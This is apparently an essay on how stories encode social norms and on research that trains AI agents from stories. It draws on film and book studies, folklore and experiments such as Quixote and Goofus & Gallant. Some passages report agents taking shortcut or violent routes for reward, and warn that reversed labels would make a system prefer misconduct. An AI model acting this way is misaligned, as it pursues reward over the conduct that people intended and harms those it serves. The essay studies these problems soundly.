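| *Aladdin* (1992) | 10% |
| *Pocahontas* (1995) | 24% |
| *Mulan* (1998) | 23% |
| *Tangled* (2010) | 52% |
| *Brave* (2012) | 74% |
| *Frozen* (2013) | 41% |

The Disney princess films of the 1990s have more adventurous heroines than the early ones, but women speak a far smaller share of the words. In *Mulan*, the heroine saves China, but men speak 77 percent of the words, even though Fought and Eisenhauer counted Mulan as a woman while she was pretending to be a man. An older corpus is not always more male-dominated than a newer one, at least by this measure.

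The main reason is the supporting cast, since a heroine in these films is usually surrounded by male sidekicks, shopkeepers and soldiers. Fought suggests that writers treat male as the default. Similarly, bears and other animals in picture books are mostly "he". A film with a female hero can therefore still add mostly male speech to a text corpus.

Princess films are also not typical of Disney. The website Polygraph analyzed about 2,000 Hollywood screenplays, including 30 Disney and Pixar films, according to Time. Male characters had more than 60 percent of the dialogue in 21 of the 30, and women had a majority in four. In *The Jungle Book* the male share was 98 percent. Polygraph found that women had 69 percent of the dialogue in *Sleeping Beauty*, close to Fought and Eisenhauer's 71 percent, which suggests that the results do not depend much on the method.

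Word counts do not show how a film portrays the people who speak. In their later book chapter, *Representation, Speech Amounts, and Talkativeness* (2022), Fought and Eisenhauer found that male characters speak more in both Disney and Pixar films, but that the films present women as the gossipy, overly talkative ones. A model that tracked who speaks most would learn that men do, while one that tracked what characters say about talking might learn the opposite. When a Pixar film has male and female co-leads, neither consistently talks over the other.

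The number of characters also explains much of the gender gap in violence. In the superhero films, male characters committed 33.4 violent acts per hour, about five times the 6.5 committed by female characters. But there were 88 major male characters and 22 major female ones, so the rates per character were closer, at about 3.8 acts per hour for men and 3.0 for women. Coyne and Whitehead found no sex difference in indirect aggression after adjusting for the number of characters, despite the stereotype that girls are the ones who gossip.

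### Genre conventions and text without pictures

Filmmakers and fans can reasonably reply to these counts that audiences do not take screen violence literally. A viewer who laughs when a cartoon cat gets flattened has not learned that flattening cats is acceptable. Someone who has seen a few superhero films knows that punching robots through buildings is part of the genre, and judges the hero on loyalty or courage instead. The light tone that Yokota and Thompson found in heroes' attacks is one way filmmakers show the audience how to take them. Hollywood's ratings body seems to accept a version of this argument. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the ratings body apparently believes that bloodless gun violence by comic-book characters does less harm. The center calls for research to test that belief.

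Viewers have to learn these conventions, though, and the youngest may not have yet. Neuroscience News' *Superhero Culture Magnifies Aggressive, Not Defending Behaviors* reports on a study by Coyne in which preschool children picked up aggression from superheroes, but not the habit of defending others. If children can miss a story's moral even when triumphant music and a smiling hero signal it, a model given only the text might miss it too.

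How much is missing depends on the kind of text. A reader of a script can tell that the hero throws the punch, and perhaps that he does so "playfully", but not how the film's images, acting and music present it. Subtitles also omit the action and often do not name the speaker, so the line "I'll kill you for this" could come from a murderer or from a sister annoyed with her brother.

This makes protagonist-based labelling hard to apply to subtitles, because the learner must first identify the protagonist and that character's lines. It also affects how the data represents gender. In *The Little Mermaid*, Ariel trades away her voice and spends much of the film communicating with gestures. Viewers see her throughout, but a model trained on the subtitles would get mainly the lines of Sebastian, the crab.

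Some signs of approval and disapproval do remain in the text. Fouts, Callan and colleagues found words such as "monster", "devil" and "wicked" applied to characters in 74 percent of the 34 Disney films they studied, with an average of 5.6 uses per film. A text-only learner could use such words to identify villains, but characters can be wrong about one another, so it would also have to work out which characters are right. In *Beauty and the Beast*, the villagers set out to kill the Beast as a monster, and Belle tells Gaston that he is the monster.

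In *Examining the Motivations of Walt Disney Heroes and Villains*, Hahn, Aley and colleagues coded characters' motives from 734 synopses of Disney films. The heroes were altruistic and the villains selfish, and this had not changed in eight decades, according to the University at Buffalo's *Study finds values of Disney’s heroes and villains stable across eight decades* (2023). The synopses may exaggerate the contrast, since a few sentences leave little room for a villain's better qualities.

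A large language model has probably been trained on summaries like these, along with reviews, fan discussions and parents' guides that list every violent incident in a film. It may therefore recognize a superhero story from a few lines and interpret the punches by the genre's conventions, which a small system trained only on scripts could not do. Its judgments about which violence is harmless fun would then come partly from people who write about films online, a different group from the people who make them.

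## Comparisons of stories across cultures and periods

Most counts of characters in children's books and films cover American or British works, so they cannot show which norms in those works are specific to English-speaking countries. Comparisons between story traditions can show this, but they usually use small samples, and how researchers pick the stories can affect the result as much as differences between the cultures do.

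### Calm smiles in Taiwan

In *Learning What Feelings to Desire*, Tsai, Louie and colleagues (2007) asked which kinds of happiness storybooks present as desirable. They expected American books to favor excitement and Taiwanese books to favor calm. They coded 2,610 faces in the pictures of 20 bestsellers from Amazon and 20 from a Taiwanese online bookseller.

Characters smiled about equally often in the Taiwanese and American bestsellers, and excited smiles were about equally common in both. Facial expressions differed mainly because the American books had few calm smiles, with the mouth and eyes closed. These made up 2.9 percent of expressions in the American books and 11.4 percent in the Taiwanese ones. Vigorous activities such as running made up 8 percent of activities in the American books and 2 percent in the Taiwanese ones.

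Only three of the Taiwanese bestsellers had Taiwanese authors. The others were translated Western books, and even these were calmer than the American bestsellers. Taiwanese publishers and parents had apparently chosen the calmer Western books. An inventory of authors' nationalities alone would therefore miss a real cultural difference. A text-only model would also miss it, because the researchers found it by coding pictures.

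Tsai and colleagues also tested whether such books influence children. They read 77 preschoolers in the two countries a story about a child's perfect day. In one version the child jumps into the pool and bangs on drums, and in the other the child floats and taps softly. The mother praises the child in both. Compared with children who heard the calm version, those who heard the exciting one chose livelier activities for an imaginary playground and had 7.6 times the odds of calling a big smile happier than a small one. The story did not change which smile they wanted for themselves. The tests came right after a single reading, so they did not measure lasting effects.

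### Who solves the problem

Psychologists often contrast individualist societies, which encourage people to pursue their own goals, with collectivist ones, which encourage them to fit in with a group. Toshie Imada's *Cultural Narratives of Individualism and Collectivism* (2012) looked for this contrast in stories from American and Japanese elementary school textbooks. The American stories stressed self-direction and achievement, while the Japanese ones stressed conformity and group harmony. The illustrations also differed, and Kuwabara and Perez (2025) cite the study among several in which American visual materials contained less information than Japanese ones.

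Japan's education ministry has to approve schoolbooks, so textbook stories are unusually good evidence of what officials want children to learn. They are weaker evidence about a country's fiction in general. Official taste also changes. After the Second World War, Japanese schoolbooks replaced military heroes with scientists and cultural figures.

The pattern is different in ordinary storybooks. In *I think I can*, Suprawati, Anggoro and Bukatko (2014) compared 20 preschool books each from Indonesia, Japan and the United States. They recorded every obstacle the main character met, where it came from and whether anyone helped.

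| | Indonesia | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles per book | 2.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Obstacles caused by the character's own qualities or behavior | 36% | 18% | 45% |
| Obstacles the character overcame alone | 61% | 77% | 44% |

Japanese heroes solved their problems alone much more often than American heroes did, the reverse of what the simple contrast predicts. (The second row is less certain because its differences were not statistically significant.) Suprawati and colleagues suggest that the Japanese books teach children to take responsibility for a problem and keep trying. This is compatible with Imada, since a child can work alone at becoming someone who fits in. It also shows that "individualist" covers several norms, and that a corpus can rank high on one and low on another.

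The coding has a weakness. One English-speaking coder read the Japanese and Indonesian books in translation, and a second coder checked only American books.

Other comparisons also fit the contrast badly. In an article for the University of California, Warren describes a study in which Chinese storybooks celebrated learning and hard work, while American and Mexican ones both emphasized self-esteem and social competence. The researchers had not expected the United States to match Mexico, which psychologists usually class as collectivist. *Cultural Stereotype and Its Hazards* (2024) goes further, arguing that accounts of the Japanese as collectivist rest mostly on casual observation. If so, when a study of stories agrees with the usual account of a country, the agreement may only show that the researchers looked for what they already believed.

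### Aunts, salmon and seasons

Cultural differences exist within countries too. Dehghani, Bang and colleagues (2013), in *Epistemologies in the Text of Children's Books*, compared 44 books by Native American authors with 44 by other authors, all for children aged four to eight. They first asked coders to judge whole sentences, but could not get them to agree reliably, so they used software to count words instead.

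| Words per 100 words of text | Native authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks, water and other inanimate nature | 4.21 | 2.52 |
| Plants | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Natural events, such as downpours | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Seasons | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Extended family, such as aunts and grandmothers | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The Native authors mentioned parents and siblings about as often as the other authors did, but mentioned the extended family about six times as often. They also named living things more precisely, for example writing "trout" where other authors wrote "fish". Dehghani and colleagues connect these habits to a view of people as part of nature, which also appeared in earlier interviews with Native American adults and children.

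Some of the gap may come from how the researchers found the books. The non-Native books were Amazon bestsellers, while the Native ones came from recommendations by Oyate, a Native-run literacy organization. Recommended books by non-Native authors might also feature trout more often than the bestsellers do. The sample also combines authors from many tribes, and the US government recognizes more than 560.

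Word counts show how often a story mentions something, but not whether the story presents it as good. For example, counting the word "grandmother" does not show whether the grandchildren obey her. Still, a system trained on stories that rarely mention grandmothers has few chances to learn how a family expects its members to treat them.

### Folklore and present-day attitudes

*Folklore* (2021), by the economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue, is the largest test of whether a society's stories match its values. It uses a catalog by the folklorist Yuri Berezkin that records which of 2,564 motifs occur in the oral traditions of each of 958 societies. A motif is an episode or image that recurs in many tales, such as a trickster who cheats other animals out of food.

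Michalopoulos and Xue first checked that the motifs reflected known facts about each society's geography and way of life. They then used software and human readers to classify motifs, and compared the results with ethnographic records and modern surveys. Three patterns stood out:

- Where tales portray men as dominant and women as submissive, women tend to have a lower position in society, both historically and today.
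- Where challenges and competitions in tales tend to end badly, people are more averse to risk.
- Where tales more often punish tricksters, people are more trusting.

The patterns also held among the children of immigrants when the researchers compared them by their parents' country of origin. This makes it less likely that the laws or economy of the country where people live fully explain the patterns. But families pass on much besides stories, so the tales may reflect the attitudes without causing them.

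The trickster result suggests that punishment in tales carries some information about norms across hundreds of societies, even though judging acts by their consequences fails for individual stories such as *King Lear*. Averaging probably helps, because the occasional tale in which a good person suffers has little effect on the total. However, the number of societies overstates the evidence, because neighboring societies borrow one another's stories and so are not independent cases.

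In *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Human Values, Morals, and Biases in Folk Tales* (2023), Winston Wu, Lu Wang and Rada Mihalcea compared the full texts of more than 1,900 tales from 27 cultures by counting words that they associated with particular values. The cultures emphasized different values, but traditional gender biases appeared across them. The researchers checked their measures against a survey of cultural values and an international index of gender gaps. They also found that public-domain fiction expressed values less than folk tales did, which suggests that folk tales would have more influence per page on a system that learns from explicit moral language.

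Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales*, used software to analyze 624 tales from Project Gutenberg. They found 4,405 male characters and 2,125 female ones, close to the two-to-one ratio in some studies of modern picture books. Before marrying, women in these tales also tend to weep, while men tend to kill.

Their results on morality are weaker. Sentences about women scored higher for care, but by less than 2 percent, and this difference disappeared when the software scored only the words for events. A high score can also reflect harm rather than caring, because the care category covers both. The word "kill" scores 0.4 for care, so an attempt to murder a heroine could raise the score for women.

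Zhou and colleagues also tried to link gender differences in the tales to national cultures, but only 161 tales had a culture label, and these covered just seven cultures, one of them "Native American". Ten moral scores and at least five dimensions of national culture allow at least 50 comparisons, of which two or three would look significant by chance. China and Japan were the only cultures in the sample that the researchers classed as long-term oriented, so a difference they attribute to long-term thinking could come from something else the two share.

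Old tales and new surveys can disagree even when both are accurate. A survey records what people, often only students or teachers, say now, while a folk tale may preserve the norms of a village two centuries ago. A developer using Norwegian fairy tales to represent present-day Norway would have to know which of the old norms Norwegians still hold. Language models are not yet a good source for this. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found that four recent models estimated the differences between societies' everyday norms at less than half their surveyed size.

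### Translators, collectors and classics

Other cultures' tales mostly appear in English-language datasets as translations, and translators change them. *Values That Are Explicitly Present in Fairy Tales* (2024), which compares German, Italian and Portuguese traditions, warns that translated fairy tales are literary adaptations and may not have the same values as the originals. In the preface to her *Japanese Fairy Tales* (1903), which is free on Project Gutenberg, Yei Theodora Ozaki wrote that she had not translated literally and had added local color and description where she liked, with young Western readers in mind.

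*Emotion displays in media*, which compared ten popular storybooks each from the United States, Romania and Turkey, included Romanian and Turkish bestsellers that had been translated from German or English. Such translations belong in a study of what Turkish children read, but they would not represent Turkish authors in a developer's corpus.

Collectors influenced the tales before any translator saw them. Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm got many of their stories from educated, middle-class acquaintances, and Wilhelm kept revising them. In the first edition, Snow White's own mother persecutes her out of jealousy, and Rapunzel gives away the prince's visits by asking why her clothes have become so tight. Later editions turned the mother into a stepmother and removed the hint of pregnancy. A system trained on the later versions would learn more about what respectable nineteenth-century German families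 wanted their children to read than about what villagers told each other.

Missionaries, colonial officials and anthropologists wrote down many of the tales from outside Europe. Storytellers may have withheld sacred or obscene stories from these collectors, who may also have favored stories they found quaint. Michalopoulos and Xue's catalog depends partly on these records. It contains short descriptions of motifs instead of full tales, which removes some of the collectors' style, but the stories that collectors never heard are still missing.

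Editors who choose the "classic" tales narrow the range further. Kay Stone argued in *Things Walt Disney Never Told Us* (1975) that popular English selections from the Grimms reprinted a few tales with passive, persecuted heroines, although the complete collection and Appalachian folklore both have bolder ones. A corpus that included every tale once would therefore differ from the selection most readers know. The web repeats the famous stories far more often, so its balance probably favors tales like "Snow White".

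How readers interpret a story also varies with their cultural context, as Wu and Piper (2026) point out in *Lessons Without Borders*, for which they collected story morals that people had written in 14 language-culture pairs. A dataset can include a story with its plot unchanged but with a moral written by someone from another culture.

### Gender in two centuries of novels

English-language fiction has also changed a great deal over time, with different aspects moving in different directions. Underwood, Bamman and Lee used software to find the characters in about 104,000 works of fiction from the late eighteenth century to the early twenty-first, and to collect the words for what each character did, owned and looked like. They then trained a statistical model to predict characters' gender from these words alone. If the model predicts gender well for a period, the fiction of that period describes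 men and women very differently.

The model's predictions were most accurate for the mid-nineteenth century and became steadily less accurate toward the present. By this measure, novels have become less stereotyped over the past 170 years. Yet between 1850 and 1950, female characters became less prominent as women's share of authorship fell.

The two declines are connected because women wrote about women more than men did. In novels by women, male and female characters received roughly equal attention, while in novels by men, female characters received about a third of it or less. Suppose the shares were 50 and 30 percent:

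women write half the novels: 0.50 × 50% + 0.50 × 30% = 40%

women write a quarter of them: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 30% = 35%

Female characters lose an eighth of their space in this example, although no individual author has changed.

The reason women's share fell is less clear. Gaye Tuchman argued in *Edging Women Out* (1989) that men took over the novel as it gained prestige. Alternatively, women who would once have written novels may have found other careers open to them. The sample comes mainly from university libraries, which may have neglected popular genres in which many women wrote, but Underwood and his co-authors still found a decline when they compared it with titles from *Publishers Weekly*, an American book-trade magazine.

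New stereotypes also replaced old ones. In mid-twentieth-century novels, women smiled and laughed while men grinned and chuckled, a distinction that earlier novels had hardly made. A check of a 1950s corpus for only Victorian stereotypes would miss it.

In the United States, the corpus of books out of copyright now ends in 1930, partway through the fall in women's authorship. It includes the period when novels distinguished most sharply between men and women, but not the recovery in women's authorship or most of the later loosening of gender roles. Models trained only on old texts reflect this selection. A corpus that covered the full two centuries would not be neutral either, because publishers issued far more novels in some decades than in others, and those decades would dominate the average.

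### Conduct that belongs to a genre

Some conduct is acceptable in one kind of story and almost nowhere else. Janice Radway studied a group of devoted romance readers in a Midwestern American town for *Reading the Romance* (1984). In their favorite novels, the hero is cold or even cruel to the heroine at first, and she later discovers that he was hiding love or an old injury. The readers disliked books in which his brutality went too far, so they were applying a norm of their own, which a system trained on the novels would have to infer. A system that treated the happy ending as a reward might learn that a woman should put up with a man's cruelty because it may be a sign of love.

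Radway's readers were customers of one bookseller around 1980, and romance has changed since. Still, genre conventions can affect even readers who know they are reading fiction. In *Love Means Never Having to Be Careful* (2000), Diekman, McDonald and Gardner found that college women who read more romances had more negative attitudes toward condoms, which rarely appear in scenes where the couple is overcome by passion. That correlation could have other causes, but in an experiment by the same researchers, adding safe sex to romance stories improved readers' attitudes toward condoms. An author could apparently change the convention without spoiling the story.

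Crime stories differ in who punishes the criminal. In a traditional whodunit, the detective identifies the murderer and usually leaves the punishment to the law. John Cawelti's *Adventure, Mystery, and Romance* (1976) describes how the hard-boiled detective, by contrast, often has to judge the criminal himself because he cannot trust the police or the courts. In an extreme example, Mickey Spillane's *I, the Jury* (1947), the hero vows to kill his friend's murderer instead of leaving the case to a court, and he does. A corpus with more Spillane than Agatha Christie would contain many more admired characters who ignore due process than one with more Christie than Spillane, even if both were labelled "crime".

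In fantasy, the unusual norms often concern authority. Farah Mendlesohn argues in *Rhetorics of Fantasy* (2008) that quest stories tend to make the hero and the reader accept what a guide or prophecy says about the world. *The Lord of the Rings* presents Aragorn's descent from ancient kings as a good reason for him to rule. Readers who would never accept hereditary rule in their own country can enjoy his coronation because they treat that justification as part of the invented world.

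These are critics' interpretations of selected books, and nobody has counted such norms across whole genres as thoroughly as researchers have counted male and female characters. Computational work suggests that some genres are very stable. In *The Life Cycles of Genres* (2016), Underwood trained models to recognize detective fiction by its vocabulary and found that one model could recognize stories from both the nineteenth century and the late twentieth. He did not test whether conduct is as stable as vocabulary, but if it is, replacing old detective novels with new ones would change the technology and slang more than the rules about when a hero may break into a suspect's house.

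## Experiments that reward agents for acting like story characters

Between 2012 and 2023, researchers built several small systems that turned stories into rewards or labels, then tested whether these made software behave better. Large language models have since overtaken these systems, but the systems are still worth studying because a reader can trace most of their norms to the people who supplied them, which is seldom possible with a modern chatbot. Those people were often paid online workers, students or the researchers themselves, rather than the stories' writers.

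### Scheherazade and its paid storytellers

Scheherazade, the earliest of these systems, learned from written accounts how ordinary situations unfold. For *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012) paid anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, roughly 60 cents a story. The workers wrote 30 accounts of going to a fast-food restaurant and 68 of taking a date to the movies, using simple sentences such as "John stands in line."

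The software first grouped sentences that described the same event. Then, for each pair of events, it calculated how confident it could be that one normally comes before the other:

confidence = (C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k)) / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of stories that contain both events, k is the number that put them in the expected order, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i stories out of n. If eight stories out of ten have people ordering before they pay, the confidence is 0.99. If only five do, it is 0.62, which is below the threshold of about 0.7. A pair that occurs in only one story scores 0.5, so it is always rejected. The accepted pairs form a plot graph, a diagram whose arrows show which events must come first.

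The graph therefore omits rare events and records what most of the workers expected to happen, which is a descriptive norm. According to DARPA, the American defense research agency that funded later stages of the work, Scheherazade can handle any topic on which people generally agree about the main events. That excludes most situations in which people need moral advice.

The workers were anonymous, but their graphs suggest how they lived. The restaurant graph includes a drive-thru lane. In the dating graph, John drives to Sally's home, picks her up and takes her to the theater, where they buy popcorn and hold hands. The researchers supplied the characters' names, so the workers may not have chosen to write about a man and a woman. Li and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk to recruit the 144 people who checked the order of events in the dating graph.

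### Quixote robs a bank

Quixote turned plot graphs into rewards. It laid out every possible route through a graph as a tree in which each branch was one complete story. An agent in a simulated world then learned by trial and error, gaining points when its action matched the next event on a branch and losing a point otherwise.

The university's announcement, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, explains that Quixote learns it will be rewarded when it acts like a story's protagonist. In the test that used real crowdsourced stories, the protagonist was a bank robber. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) used 60 Mechanical Turk accounts of how John robs a bank where Sally is the teller. An agent that earned points only for getting John out with the money had him walk in, open the cash register, take the cash and leave. Harrison and Riedl counted this as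 a failure because John deals with Sally or the police in every story.

Agents trained on the stories followed plots that the workers described. When the researchers loosened the rule for matching sentences to actions, John showing Sally his gun counted as a match for many different plot events and earned the agent points. The researchers wanted to create believable characters for games, so none of this was a mistake, but the results show that the method rewards agents for following a story whether or not the story endorses the conduct.

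### The pharmacy errand

The better-known pharmacy example involved no crowdworkers. In Harrison and Riedl (2016), *Towards Learning From Stories*, the researchers drew the plot graph by hand. It generates 213 stories in which a customer sees a doctor, withdraws money, buys medicine and goes home. Each event earned a reward in proportion to how common it was:

reward = 10 × share of the stories that contain the event

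The agent lost one point for doing anything outside the stories. After 200,000 practice runs, it got a prescription, withdrew the money, bought the strong medicine and returned home. Each medical examination had a 25 percent chance of failing. If both the clinic and the doctor failed to produce a prescription, which would happen about 6 percent of the time, the agent bought a weaker medicine instead of stealing the strong one.

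These rewards explain why Riedl said that Quixote merely prefers not to steal. The agent loses a point for anything that is not in the stories, whether it is theft or picking up a stranger's dropped keys. A courtesy that occurred in one story out of twenty would earn half a point, and an event that occurred in all of them would earn ten. The graph has no event for standing in line, although the university's announcement listed waiting patiently among the things Quixote would reward. The habits in the pharmacy experiment are the ones that two researchers in Atlanta thought a customer should have.

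### Goofus and Gallant

Riedl and Harrison next worked with a published comic, *Goofus & Gallant*, in *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019). The comic dates from 1940 and comes from the American children's magazine *Highlights*. In each strip, Gallant behaves properly and Goofus does not. Protagonist-based labelling should work better here than almost anywhere else, because the comic's creators intend everything Gallant does as an example to follow.

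Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017 because social conventions had changed a great deal since 1940. This left out 55 of the comic's 78 years. They extracted 1,387 sentences, labelled Gallant's acts normative and Goofus's non-normative, and replaced both names with pronouns. With the names left in, a classifier could have told normative acts from non-normative ones by name alone.

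The researchers trained several classifiers on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. They also tested the classifiers on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1928 writers' manual, and on plot summaries from science-fiction fan sites. The two best classifiers, BERT and XLNet, were language models already trained on large amounts of other text.

| Share of sentences labelled correctly | *Goofus & Gallant* | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
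|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the comic | 90.8% | 74.1% | 65.0% |
| XLNet, trained on the comic | 84.6% | 54.3% | 73.1% |
| BERT, with further training on the new collection | – | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| Always choosing the more common label | about 51% | about 74% | about 63% |

The last row is calculated from the error rates that Frazier and colleagues published. It makes BERT's *Plotto* result much less impressive, because a program that ignored the sentences and always gave the same answer would do as well. BERT had still learned something, since it found about half of the sentences with the rarer label and the one-answer program would find none. XLNet beat the one-answer program by ten points on science fiction but did much worse than that program on *Plotto*. The often-quoted scores of 74 and 73 percent come from two different classifiers, and neither did well on both collections.

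BERT also did better on the comic than 20 human participants, who averaged 81.8 percent. But the researchers had asked the participants to consider whether the behavior was surprising, not whether it was right. The participants failed to recognize about 23 percent of Gallant's acts as normative, perhaps because they found it surprising that a child would do things like finish his chores before playing.

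### What the test collections left out

*Plotto* is William Wallace Cook's list of situations that he thought writers could build stories from. Most of these situations were not used for the classifiers.

| | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | 1,462 | 4,592 |
| After the researchers' selection | 900 | 800 |
| After removing items that labellers disagreed about | 555 | 445 |
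| Share lost through disagreement | 38% | 44% |

The researchers removed 562 plot events from *Plotto*, 38 percent of the book, because the original contains overtly racist and misogynistic material. That is understandable, and it spared the paid labellers from reading it. But it also means that the test could not reveal how a classifier trained on Gallant's manners would judge racist or misogynistic conduct. The norms behind the cut were the researchers' own, although Riedl had opposed hand-picking stories. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno said in Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil* that he saw no way to avoid filtering, and the *Plotto* experiment bears him out. (The larger cut to the science-fiction collection was less contentious, since the researchers were mainly looking for sentences about what characters did.)

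Five labellers then judged each remaining item. Those who judged *Plotto* items, at least, were in the United States. Frazier and colleagues discarded *Plotto* items with more than one dissenting vote and science-fiction items with any. The stricter rule makes a large difference. If the five labellers vote independently, an item's chances of surviving are as follows.

| Share of people who would call the act normative | Survives the *Plotto* rule | Survives the science-fiction rule |
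|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 77% |
| 80% | 74% | 33% |
| 60% | 42% | 9% |

An act that one person in five objects to would usually be dropped from the science-fiction collection. The boy who steals a loaf for his hungry sister would probably divide a panel of five, so a system tested on the remaining acts would never have to judge him, and its scores would reflect only the easy cases. Minority views are affected most. If one person in ten belongs to a group that judges an act differently from everyone else, the group's view would become the official label about once in 2,200 times, even under the more lenient rule.

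Dropping contested items can be justified because a classifier's answer cannot be right or wrong if people do not agree on the correct answer. The alternative is to keep the votes and test whether the classifier can predict the share of people who would approve, such as 60 percent. That would record how much people disagree, but not why.

The question about surprise causes another problem, because the comic's labels express injunctive norms while the test labels are supposed to record descriptive ones. It is not clear that the labellers kept to descriptive norms. In one science-fiction sentence, the *Star Wars* commander Thrawn opens fire on two hostile forces while they are distracted. The official label is non-normative, although the instructions were to judge by the standards of the fictional universe, where such an attack is hardly surprising. Some labellers may have been answering a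 moral question instead. If so, the wording of the task caused part of the disagreement that led to items being removed.

### Steering an agent with Gallant's manners

The next step was to let the comic-trained classifier guide an agent's actions. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) built three small text worlds. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, either by beating an informant and shooting the robber or by a longer route that includes asking politely and persuading the robber to surrender. In another, a post office clerk earns points for stamping forms and misses out on some by stopping to help people.

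Fifty Mechanical Turk workers wrote descriptions of the possible actions, and the classifier scored each description. One version of the agent used the scores to adjust its preferences:

new preference = old preference × (normative score − non-normative score)

An agent rewarded only for finishing the task took the violent route through the robbery because it was shorter. All three comic-guided agents favored the peaceful route, and two took it almost every time. Labels taken from superhero films would have marked much of the fighting as acceptable, so the choice of hero mattered a great deal. In the post office, only the agent that used the formula above helped people often, and it earned about 40 percent of the highest score the researchers observed.

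The classifier was a shaky guide, however. These are its average scores for some of the actions:

| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Helping teammates | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Annoying teammates | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Making fun of others | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Shooting the robbers | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Beating the informant | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Going south | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The model trained on *Highlights* rated walking south as worse than mocking people. Al Nahian and colleagues also tried three differently worded sets of action descriptions for the robbery, and with one set the same kind of agent mixed peaceful and violent actions. The agent's norms thus came partly from *Highlights* and partly from whichever worker had described the action.

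The third world, in which a player gets ready for a game, is weaker evidence. In it, two of the agents chose normative actions about 40 percent of the time, but the paper defines these as any available actions that neither advance the task nor make it fail. Taken literally, this definition would include actions that annoy teammates.

### Retraining on another culture's stories

Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier reflects Western, and specifically American, norms, but say that anyone can retrain it on stories from another culture. Al Nahian and colleagues say the same of their agents, but add that suitable collections are uncommon. They are right about the software, which would accept any set of labelled sentences. However, retraining would take more than a new set of stories, and neither paper reports trying it.

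The stories first need labels. *Goofus & Gallant* is unusual because it marks every act as good or bad, but 23 years of monthly strips still yielded only about five sentences a month. Most folktales and novels would need someone to add the labels, and the results would depend on whether that person was a grandmother in a village or a graduate student in the capital. Norms also change within a culture, so a Korean or Nigerian team would have to decide which decades' norms still apply, as Frazier and colleagues did.

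The classifier's norms also come from its pretraining data. Before it was trained on the comic strips, BERT had learned English from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, which includes self-published American romance novels. Retraining it on translated Korean comics would add only a little about Korean manners to what it had learned from those texts. A better attempt would start with a model trained on Korean text.

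Finally, the test would have to include acts on which the two cultures differ. Children's comics in most countries probably present hitting as wrong, so a classifier trained on American strips could score well on Korean ones without having learned any norms specific to Korea. The informative cases might concern how to address an elder or whether to contradict a teacher. If the labellers came from both countries, the rule that discards cases they disagree on would remove these.

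Retraining can also go wrong on purpose. Both papers warn that reversing the labels would produce a system that prefers to act like Goofus.

### A single story as the guide

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) requires only one short story rather than a large labelled collection. Its software converts a sentence such as "I drink coffee in the kitchen" into facts such as (you, drink, coffee). The agent then plays a text game and earns a bonus each time it makes one of the story's facts true in the game.

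For a game about getting to work, a person wrote a story in which the character eats a Pop-Tart and showers before leaving. The agent trained on this story averaged 16 steps, compared with 7 for the ordinary agent, and won just as often. Among people who compared transcripts, 64 percent thought the story-trained agent's behavior showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms, while 9 percent preferred the ordinary agent. At least ten people judged each comparison, so the percentages are rough.

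The method rewards agents for following a story, regardless of the behavior it depicts. Peng and colleagues also wrote stories about a thief, a thug, a "bum" and an adventurer. Judges recognized the intended character 58 to 73 percent of the time, and the thug was the easiest to recognize.

This makes it easy to change whose norms an agent follows, since anyone can write a paragraph about their own morning. But one person's morning doesn't represent a whole culture's, and Peng and colleagues also tried having ChatGPT write the story. In its version for the same game, the character showered, got dressed, checked for keys and perhaps drank some coffee. Judges again preferred the trained agent, by 71 percent to 14. The norms in this case came from whatever ChatGPT had learned about a normal morning rather than from an identifiable storyteller.

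### Text games with moral labels

Other researchers labelled what players could do in existing stories. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. Graduate students and computer science undergraduates spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally significant event. Crowdworkers could not have done this because it required learning a 1980s programming language, so the labels came from a small group who were willing to learn it.

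The students marked an event if it was significant under any one of several moral traditions. This is almost the opposite of the rule for *Plotto*, where two objections were enough to remove an item. The students' rule keeps more contested conduct, but the traditions are Western, and the works cited for them range from Aristotle and Justinian to Kant and Rawls. Hendrycks and colleagues say the labels should not be treated as absolute or unchanging.

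When expert players played the games, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned them points were immoral. An agent trained on these rewards would therefore learn from the game designers that theft and violence are sometimes rewarded, although the designers were only writing puzzles.

The students' labels were meant for testing agents, not training them. To improve the agents' behavior, Hendrycks and colleagues heavily penalized any action that a separate classifier, trained on an existing collection of everyday moral judgments, classified as immoral. Immoral conduct, weighted by severity, fell by 39 percent with almost no loss of progress. However, the agents earned less than 4 percent of the available score with or without the classifier, so they met only a fraction of the games' moral situations.

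In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a much larger collection of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes. They used GPT-4 for most of the labelling and reported that it labelled better than human annotators. Over about a decade, the source of the norms had changed from paid storytellers to students and then to a language model.

Language models then replaced the agents as well. A current AI agent is usually a language model that has learned from many texts that customers pay for medicine, and its developers adjust its behavior further in post-training. Nobody needs to draw a plot graph for a trip to the pharmacy any more, but it is now much harder to find out whose norms the agent follows when it stands in line.

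## Experiments that vary which texts a language model reads

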